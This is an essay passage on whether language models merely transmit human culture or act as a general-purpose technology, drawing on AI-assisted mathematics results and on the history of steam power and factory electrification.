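An older argument also holds that language models only rearrange what people have written. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means involving chance. Most of the paper was about the harms of building ever larger models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from unexamined text.

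Both groups deny that there is a mind behind a language model's text. Bender and her co-authors argue that the text expresses nobody's intention to communicate and that readers supply the meaning themselves, so on the parrot argument its fluency is misleading. Farrell and colleagues argue that the model summarises the work of many human writers, so its output is real information, transmitted imperfectly. Their cultural argument more easily explains why the models are useful, and it depends less on what "meaning" or "understanding" requires.

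### Children, teapots and circles

Some of Gopnik's evidence comes from experiments comparing models with children. She distinguishes imitation, which passes on what a culture already has, from innovation, which adds to it. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested this distinction in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, a paper from when GPT-4 was new.

The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults on several problems, and gave the models written versions. In one problem, participants had to draw a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a teapot with a round base, which they could trace around; or a stove, which was no help. The researchers also asked which object went best with a compass, which requires only familiar associations.

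On the association question, GPT-4 chose the expected object about 83% of the time, close to the children's 88% and the adults' 85%. On the problem-solving question, GPT-4 chose the useful object 76% of the time, compared with about 85% for the children and 96% for the adults, and the other models scored below 60%.

Kosoy and her colleagues also used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. Children experimented with it and worked out whether it needed one object or a combination. The language models of the time did badly at inferring the rule from a written record.

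These results fitted Gopnik's view, but they weren't strong evidence about what language models can't do in principle. GPT-4 was only nine points behind the children on the task meant to separate innovation from imitation, and it was given words, while the children saw animations. The paper's subtitle refers to things children can do that the models "cannot (yet)", and all the models in the study are now several generations old.

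### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a harder test because nobody has written down the answers. Someone still has to check that a model's solution is correct and wasn't already in the literature.

OpenAI's early claims failed the second check. In late 2025 the company announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the more than 1,000 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the model had in fact searched the web and found solutions that others had overlooked. This is what a cultural technology should do, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said afterwards that the point was to help researchers navigate existing knowledge. Ten days later the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had proved another Erdős problem. That proof was new and a proof checker accepted it, but the model had solved an easier version of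 the problem, which followed from a known result.

The claims became much harder to dismiss in 2026. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. But in a run with a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved only two of the 68 open Erdős problems in a set from the research group Epoch AI. Even this low score is informative, because a system that could only repeat known answers should score zero unless some of the answers were already in print.

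In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on it with the help of AI tools, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Buckmaster said OpenAI had used the same approach as theirs. Critics accused the company of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI strongly denies this. If the accusation were true, the result would look more like transmission of existing work than it first appeared. Many people found the solution credible, but as of late November it had no formal recognition.

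### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results came from a fixed procedure that averaged about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. The claimed results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science.

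Not all of this is established. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error in one paper affected two others and led to the withdrawals, and the company revised 14 more papers. Many of the results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The mathematicians who advised the company on the release had not endorsed the results, and independent review was still under way in mid-October.

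Some papers are also very hard to read, which is a poor result for a technology that is supposed to pass knowledge between people. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, it would have gone in the bin.

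### The Riemann Hypothesis

Independent checking has gone furthest for the most famous result. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis states that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how accurately one can estimate the number of primes below a given size.

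On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and an internal version of Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, and the next day the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement of "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

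A formal check can mislead if the computer has proved a slightly different statement from the one intended, or if the checker has a bug. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes how the mathematicians dealt with both risks. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Separately written checkers also accepted the proof. These checks don't require trusting Claude, because Lean's checker applies logical rules literally, not statistically, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

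The checks also cover a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function mathematicians would like to extend it to. The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December, the institute had not decided how to treat a proof found with AI, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

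International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. It also quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof. Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) reports that one team has cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of its methods. Here knowledge is moving from a model's output into human culture, the opposite of the direction the cultural reading describes.

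The claim that language models only pass on what people already know is false. Some of Shalizi's statements come close to it, such as that the models aren't reasoning systems and offer "stored and accumulated intellect" rather than creative intelligence. But Farrell and colleagues never endorsed it as a group. They suggested that models might find patterns "invisible to any particular human" and help science by connecting distant fields.

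Whether the Riemann proof is a case of this depends on the kind of mathematics it contains. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. A new connection would fit the cultural reading well, but a new type of mathematics would be much harder to reconcile with it. Nobody can say which the proof contains until specialists have understood it.

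### Training by trial and error

The best objection to the cultural reading is that a model trained against an automatic checker can learn solutions that were not in its training text, which a summary of that text could not contain.

Farrell and colleagues discuss only further training in which people rate the answers, and they count the ratings as another form of human knowledge. That is fair for ratings, but it doesn't apply to a checker that tests whether code runs. A year later, Farrell and Shalizi still call language models "no more than" summaries of their training text, processed afterwards to handle more complex tasks. That description leaves out how much the processing can add.

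Shalizi comes closest to a direct reply, in a footnote. He says developers don't have to match the distribution of the training text and can deliberately "tilt" it towards something else. He thinks the possibilities are huge, and mentions a hobbyist's image model that trained almost entirely on its own earlier output until it depicted a fantasy world of its own. A model that has learned from a checker would then still be a device for sampling text, but not the kind of text people had written. This is consistent, but it greatly weakens the reason for calling the technology cultural, which was its link to what people had written.

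The social half of the theory offers a better reply. Shalizi notes in another footnote that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things no individual could, though he has no idea what the equivalent for language models might be. The Riemann proof could be an example. People posed the problem, built Mathlib and wrote the checker, and one of them chose the approach. On this view the discovery belongs to the whole arrangement, as a scientific result belongs partly to the journals and laboratories behind it. But in a market or a laboratory the new ideas come from the people taking part, and Farrell and colleagues themselves say that such institutions would be useless without people who innovate. Some of the new ideas in the Riemann proof seem to have come from the model.

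It is unclear how far this extends beyond mathematics. Farrell and Shalizi cite evidence that language models become less coherent the longer they reason. A checker can catch the resulting mistakes in mathematics, and tests play a similar role in much of programming. No such check exists for a public official weighing help for the unemployed against another goal, because people disagree about what a correct answer would be. For such work, developers still have to rely on human writing and ratings, and the account of language models as lossy summaries remains a good guide to how the models fail.

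## The steam engine as a comparison

For people who see language models as a general-purpose technology, steam is the oldest precedent, and they usually take it as a reason for patience. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, expects AI to raise productivity through many small gains that arrive later than its promoters say, as happened with steam. (MAMLM is his abbreviation for modern advanced machine-learning models.)

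### From mine pumps to steamships

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built an engine to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Reheating the cylinder at every stroke wasted so much fuel that the engine suited few places except coal mines. In 1769 James Watt patented a way to condense the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder stayed hot.

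The first steam engines rocked a beam up and down, which suited pumps but not machinery that has to rotate. In the 1780s Watt began to sell engines that turned a shaft, which mills could use. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2018), in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, note that people had known for centuries how to convert one motion into the other.

Mills already had a good source of rotary power in the waterwheel. The historian John Kanefsky estimated how much power of each kind Britain had, in horsepower, Watt's unit for comparing an engine with the horses it replaced:

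| Year | Steam | Water | Wind | Steam's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

Steam power did not match water power until 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent, and water power more than tripled between 1760 and 1870. In the United States, steam did not overtake water until the 1860s.

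These figures come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the main study of steam's effect on growth, by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. He attributes much of the delay to the slow adoption of high-pressure steam. Watt's engines used low pressure. Engineers later found that high pressure needed far less coal, but it also required boilers that could withstand it. Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where coal was expensive for the tin mines, and by the early 1830s Cornish improvements were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year. Lancashire's cotton mills didn't adopt them because coal was cheap there, the new engines cost more to install, and mills needed very steady power. High pressure became profitable in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s.

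Railways spread much faster. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of a year's GDP. Steamships came later because they had to carry their own fuel. One crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but early ships burned so much coal that they had little room for cargo. Even in 1870, voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were unprofitable.

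### How growth accounting works

Economists use growth accounting to divide a country's growth among its causes. To find what one technology added to the growth of output per worker, they add two terms:

contribution = (share of national income × growth of its capital per worker) + (share of output × its own productivity growth)

The first term is the gain from giving each worker more of the equipment, weighted by the share of national income that the equipment's owners earn. The second is the gain from the technology getting better or cheaper.

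Between 1850 and 1870, for example, railway profits came to 2.1% of national income and railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year, so the first term is 0.021 × 5.9 = 0.12 percentage points a year. Railways produced 4.0% of output, and their productivity grew by 3.5% a year, so the second term is 0.14. Railways therefore added 0.26 points a year to the growth of output per worker.

Crafts calculates the second term for stationary engines from their costs. A horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. Multiplying the saving of £3.90 by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

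His results, in percentage points a year, are:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

So steam added almost nothing to productivity growth during the industrial revolution and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention. Even at its peak, it accounted for only about a third of the growth in output per worker, which Crafts's figures for the whole economy imply was a little over 1% a year in the middle of the century. Computers and communications equipment added more in the United States between 1974 and 1990 than steam had at its peak, at 0.68 percentage points a year, though economists were complaining at the time that they couldn't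 find computers in the productivity statistics.

The estimates describe what happened, which isn't quite the same as how much slower growth would have been without steam. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued in 1964 that the first term shouldn't count towards that slowdown, because without steam investors would have put their money into something else and earned a normal return. If he is right, steam's peak contribution falls from 0.41 to 0.21.

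### Why steam added so little before 1850

The formula multiplies the growth of steam power by its share of national income. Between 1800 and 1830 steam horsepower per worker grew quickly, by 3.9% a year, but income from engines was only about 0.4% of national income, so the first term comes to less than 0.02 percentage points. In 1830 steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. As late as 1870 almost half of all steam power was in mining and cotton, while farming and most services hardly used it.

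Mill owners had sensible reasons to wait. A Watt engine in 1800 cost more to buy per horsepower than a Newcomen engine had in 1760 (£56 against £42). It was much cheaper to run, but the yearly cost of steam power stayed at about £20 per horsepower until the 1830s, before falling to £13.40 by 1850 and £8 by 1870. The Economist's *The AI boom* (2023) reports another explanation, from the economic historian Robert Allen, who thinks early industrialists lacked the capital to build plants and machines and had to accumulate it from profits. That could be true as well, since a high price is a bigger obstacle to someone short of capital.

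Technology was still important in the industrial revolution. A companion paper, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004), attributes all of the acceleration in output per worker to technological change. Most of that change wasn't steam. For instance, the inventors who made the big advances in textile machinery had other sources of power in mind.

### Knock-on effects

One objection to growth accounting is that it credits steam only with what happened in steam. If a new technology lets other industries reorganise and become more productive, the gain appears in their figures. For example, when electric motors later replaced steam in factories, owners could rearrange their machines, but an account of the motor industry would not include the benefit. This makes the idea of a general-purpose technology harder to test, because Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's third criterion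 concerns gains in other industries.

Crafts accepts that his estimates leave such effects out, but thinks they were negligible before 1850. Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals, so railways did little to change where industry was. He finds the effects more plausible after 1850. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, had better valves that delivered power smoothly and efficiently, and it probably encouraged larger factories in bigger industrial towns. Cheaper shipping also let countries specialise. Adding these effects would make steam's contribution larger, but the timing of that contribution would be the same or later.

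His figures for the whole economy also limit how much of steam's contribution can be missing. Total factor productivity in Britain grew by only 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831, and that includes any productivity gains from steam in other industries. Crediting steam with all of that growth would still give a modest number. The limit doesn't cover extra investment that steam may have encouraged elsewhere.

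### Field's doubt about the category

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. In a passage from 2011 that Bekar and colleagues quote, he points out that some inventions with a single purpose, such as the cotton gin, had large effects on productivity, while others with very general uses, such as the felt-tipped pen, made little difference. If he is right, knowing that a technology is general-purpose doesn't help much in predicting its effect on an economy.

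Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen doesn't qualify. They define a general-purpose technology by six characteristics, one of which is that it has no close substitutes, and a pen has many. The others are that the technology starts crude and improves, has a wide range of uses, and complements three groups of technologies: those that support it, those it makes possible, and those that transform society. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, but economists also distinguish monopolies from competitive industries without an exact dividing line.

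This keeps the category defensible but makes it less useful for forecasting. Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave effects on growth out of their definition and say the theory requires neither a slowdown nor a surge. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, had looked for a surge from electricity in manufacturing in five countries and found no general one. So even if language models are a general-purpose technology in this sense, that doesn't imply any particular rate of growth.

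Under the rule about substitutes, steam probably wouldn't have qualified as a general-purpose technology in 1800, because a waterwheel was a close substitute for a steam engine in most British mills. Bekar and colleagues would accept this, since they think technologies grow into the category. They say the electronic computer was clearly outside it in 1950 and clearly inside by 1990. Language models could now be in a similar position to steam in 1800, since a person who already does the job is a close substitute for much of what they do.

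### Coal per horsepower-hour and price per answer

The steam engine improved slowly by the standards of computing. According to Crafts, a Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, and a Watt engine burned 12.5. High-pressure engines of the kind pioneered in Cornwall cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century, and very high-pressure engines cut it to 2 pounds early in the twentieth. The fall from 30 to 5 took about 90 years, a rate of 2% a year.

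For language models, the closest thing to a horsepower is a fixed score on a benchmark. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) measures how fast the price of reaching such a score falls. It identifies the cheapest model at each date that matched a given score on each of six benchmarks, then fits a trend to the prices per token. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For example, matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024.

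*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT FutureTech group, gives a much lower figure, 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It uses the cost of running the whole benchmark, which is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. Reasoning models use many more tokens, so they can be expensive to run even when each token is cheap. Epoch left them out for that reason.

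Gundlach and colleagues offer two more explanations for the gap. They include far more models per benchmark, and their data start in April 2024, so they miss what may have been an unusually rapid early period. The second explanation fits badly with Epoch's data, in which the median rate rises from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when Epoch excludes data from before January 2024. However, some of Epoch's fastest rates are based on very little data. Its figure of about 400-fold a year for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions comes from four prices over less than eight months, during which the actual price fell about 33-fold.

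The MIT figure seems the better one to compare with steam, because a mill owner cared about the cost of driving the spindles rather than the cost of each piston stroke. The figure is still uncertain, since the 90% confidence interval for the science questions runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold a year, and the one for software engineering includes no fall at all. List prices, unadjusted for quality, have fallen more slowly than either group's central estimates. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives a median price of about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026, a fall of roughly 4-fold a year.

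The disagreement hardly matters for a comparison with steam. The yearly cost of a steam horsepower fell by a factor of 2.5 between 1760 and 1850, before adjusting for inflation. A language model's price falls that far in five to seven months at the MIT rate and in under three months at Epoch's. Coal per horsepower-hour measures physical efficiency, so its counterpart is the amount of computation a task needs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this amount is falling about 3-fold a year. At that rate, the sixfold improvement in coal efficiency that took steam 90 years would take about 20 months.

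### From cheaper power to growth

A faster fall in price does not necessarily bring faster economic effects, and the history of steam is evidence of this. Crafts estimates that the productivity of steam power grew by 2.8% a year between 1760 and 1800, when Watt's engine arrived, and by 1.7% a year between 1870 and 1910. Yet these improvements added only 0.005 percentage points a year to growth in the earlier period, compared with 0.05 in the later one, because British industry had just 35,000 steam horsepower in use in 1800 and millions by the later period.

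The same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose firms spend 0.1% of GDP on them and the price falls by 90% in a year. The saving on what firms already buy is 0.09% of GDP, and another 90% fall the next year saves only 0.009%. Any large gain has to come from new uses. These can open up quite suddenly even when the technology improves smoothly, as happened with steamships. Marine engines had been getting more efficient for decades, but voyages to the Far East became profitable only once the coal they required left enough room for cargo, which happened by the 1890s.

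The price of a fixed level of performance is also no guide to uses that need a higher level. A refund agent that makes too many mistakes is no more useful to an airline at a tenth of the price. The best models may do the job, but Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running whichever model is best on a benchmark has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. They also estimate that about half of the measured progress on the science questions is associated with higher spending per run.

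The steam engine shows that a technology can eventually matter enormously after barely registering in growth figures for decades, so weak figures for AI today aren't good evidence that it will stay unimportant. We can't infer from this precedent how long the wait will be. Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and thinks computers were quicker than either. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the IMF's magazine, takes this as a reason to expect AI's effects sooner. But three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the length of each delay depends on the starting date chosen. Counting from Newcomen's engine instead of Watt's adds 57 years to steam's delay.

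Kishtainy also thinks AI is probably a new method of invention, which steam never was. In an 1863 essay, Samuel Butler suggested that the improving machines of the steam age would succeed humanity, but people had to think up every improvement. If language models can do some of that thinking, or write the software that firms need in order to use them, they could shorten their own delay, which no steam engine could do.

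## The electrification of factories as a comparison

A factory that replaced its waterwheel with a steam engine could keep most of its other machinery, since both turned the same kind of shaft. Electric motors eventually let owners build a different sort of factory, but American manufacturers took about forty years to make that change. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite electrification because of this delay.

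The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification a famous example in 1990, when he used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), by the energy analyst Warren Devine, is the best guide to what went on inside the factories. It draws mostly on reports by engineers and manufacturers in the journals of the time.

### Shafts and belts

In most steam-powered factories, one engine drove every machine. It turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts connected the shorter shafts to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. In tall buildings, belts also ran through holes in the floors, which could let fires spread between stories.

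All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were working. Devine found estimates that turning the shafts alone used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A large plant could have thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of oil drippers for workers to fill, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory stopped.

### From one motor to hundreds

American manufacturers probably began to drive machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they just replaced the engine with a motor. In 1895, F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor, visited a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, and found the motors in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill's owners had gained a cheaper source of power, a dam upriver, but hadn't changed how power moved around the building. This was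 reasonable, since they had to replace only the power source in a system they already understood. One shoe factory in Maine still worked this way in 1962.

In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady had 43 motors. With this "group drive", a manager could stop one department without stopping the rest, and the factory typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. Departments could also face in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to drive by belt from a single shaft.

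The last step was "unit drive", with a motor on every machine. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against this except for the largest machines, because each motor had to meet its machine's maximum demand, while a motor shared by a group of machines only had to meet their average demand. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity.

Unit drive removed the shafts, and this mattered more than the power it saved. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and move them later. Overhead cranes could run where belts had been in the way, and skylights let in daylight. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that factory walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, and that a long single-storey layout let materials pass through the plant faster and with less doubling back.

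Factories gained more from higher output than from savings on power, which were too small to justify much of the conversion. According to Devine, fuel or electricity made up between 0.5% and 3% of production costs, and the whole cost of driving machinery was probably closer to 5% than 10%. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that many were producing 20% or 30% more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those firms had chosen to convert and were describing their own success, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

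### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures show how slowly electricity spread and how late the gains appeared. The two productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100:

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.2% a year between 1899 and 1919, then by 5.6% a year in the following decade. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years, then rose by half in ten years. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Its growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

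In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) adapted the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers, saying that someone in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". But electricity was not yet widespread. In 1899 it lit 3% of American homes and supplied under 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, so it could hardly have affected national productivity figures.

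Devine gives several reasons why unit drive came so late. Cheap electricity wasn't widely available. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and power companies didn't supply most of it until the next decade. Toolmakers had also designed their machines for belts and had to adapt them. As late as 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Finally, few owners would scrap equipment that still worked. David and Wright give this last reason the most weight, and they think many firms switched in the 1920s because it was a good time to build new plants.

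Other things besides electricity changed in that decade. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly wages in industry, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer. In a 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine himself mentions a rival explanation from the historian Alfred Chandler, who credited large firms run by salaried managers.

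Britain is a useful check because it adopted the same technology in a different labour market. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing had risen from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, a much smaller acceleration than the American one. Ristuccia and Solomou also found no general productivity surge across five countries. Electrification probably made the American surge possible but was not enough to produce it.

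### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) complements David's account with economic theory. It argues that a new general-purpose technology at first makes productivity look lower than it is, and later makes it look higher. To use the technology, firms have to spend money on retraining people and redesigning how they work. This produces something valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count it as an asset.

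Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing goods worth $100,000 a year. Ten of them stop producing goods and spend two years redesigning the firm's processes. They then return to their old jobs, and the new processes raise everyone's output by 15%.

| | Workers producing goods | Workers redesigning | Measured output per year | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
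| During | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $90,000 |
| After | 100 | 0 | $11.5 million | $115,000 |

During the redesign, the firm still pays 100 people, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten are developing a better way of working. If we value that work at the $1 million a year of output the firm gives up for it, total output hasn't fallen. When the ten go back, measured productivity jumps by 28%, although the firm is only 15% above where it started. The 15% slightly overstates the gain, because some of the extra $1.5 million a year is a return on the $2 million spent on the redesign, just as it would be on a $2 million machine.

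For a whole economy, the size of the error in growth depends on three things multiplied together:

true growth − measured growth = (hidden investment per $1 of measured investment) × (measured investment as a share of output) × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

If firms make $3 in unmeasured investment for every $1 measured, measured investment is 0.2% of output, and investment is growing 20 percentage points faster than the stock of capital, the official figures understate productivity growth by 3 × 0.002 × 0.20, or 0.12 percentage points. Once investment grows more slowly than the stock, the last term turns negative and the figures overstate productivity growth. The error disappears when the two grow at the same rate.

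In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether hidden investment in AI could explain America's disappointing growth. To explain it, that investment would have had to reach about $107 billion in 2017, or 2.7 to 4.1 times companies' measured spending on AI. They thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies spent far less, so AI can't explain most of the slowdown. A revision of the paper describes the AI effect as "small but growing". The effect of older technology was much larger. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that counting hidden investment related to computers puts productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

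These estimates depend on the stock market. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the method attributes much of the difference to hidden investment. But investors may also be paying for market power, or may be too optimistic, which is an obvious worry with AI. The theory also assumes that the hidden investment eventually earns back its cost. If the ten workers' redesign fails, the firm has wasted two years of their time and the dip in productivity was real. Productivity figures would be weak in either case, so weak figures can't confirm that a boom is coming.

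The J-curve also differs from what happened in most factories before 1919. A mill that had a motor in the basement but kept the old belts upstairs had no hidden gains in productivity, because it hadn't reorganised. Weak productivity figures for AI could likewise mean either that firms are building something the statistics miss or that they have hardly begun to reorganise.

### "Drop-in replacement"

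Arvind Narayanan drew on electrification in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. He argued against the idea that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for human workers, taking over their jobs while everything around them stays the same. Factory owners tried electricity as a drop-in replacement for steam, he said, and it did not work. They needed 40 years to develop an approach that did, which involved reorganising the factory around the assembly line and changing training, hiring and labour laws. Narayanan thinks most firms have hardly begun to make similar changes for AI.

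Narayanan expects AI to follow a similar course over "a couple of decades", and claims that this last stage has not really started even in software engineering, where people took up AI early. He makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. That seems to be a change of mind, or at least of emphasis, since in a 2025 conversation reported by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, he said he didn't think even recursive self-improvement would break the pattern.

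"Did not work" slightly overstates the history. The motor in the Taftville basement drove the looms well, but it made little difference to productivity because power was such a small part of the mill's costs. Even free power would have saved only a few per cent. Wages are a much larger cost for most firms, so an agent that could do a worker's job unaided might save a lot of money without any reorganisation. The history of motors does not show whether agents will be able to do that.

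The comparison works better for the way most people use language models now, as help with one part of an otherwise unchanged job. DeLong, who also draws on David, gives a neat example of how little this may achieve. Suppose a tool lets everyone write three times as fast. Then everyone also has three times as much to read. Someone who spends four hours a day writing and four reading now writes for 80 minutes and reads for 12 hours. If w is the share of time a person used to spend writing, the day gets shorter only if

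w/3 + 3(1 − w) < 1

which means w has to be more than three-quarters. The example assumes that people read everything and don't get a model to summarise it, but that is rather the point. To benefit from faster writing, an office has to change who writes what, and who needs to read it.

### What language models don't have to wait for

The obvious objection to the electricity comparison is that much of the forty years was spent on things language models don't need. Power companies had to build generating stations and lines, toolmakers had to redesign their lathes, and manufacturers had to put up new buildings. Firms can use a language model over the internet, on computers they already have. O'Reilly is right that AI has physical bottlenecks too, in chips, data centres and electricity, but these mostly affect the companies that supply it. Their customers start roughly where American factories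 stood in the late 1910s, when they could buy cheap electricity from power companies.

Measured from that point, electrification looks much faster. The electric share of factory drive rose from 53% to 78% in ten years, and productivity surged in the same period. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factories had caught up with America's by the end of the decade. David and Wright's explanation is that a latecomer can copy what works without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. If we exclude the time spent building the grid, the precedent might suggest a wait of ten or fifteen years rather than forty.

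I would not lean on that number, and neither would they.

 

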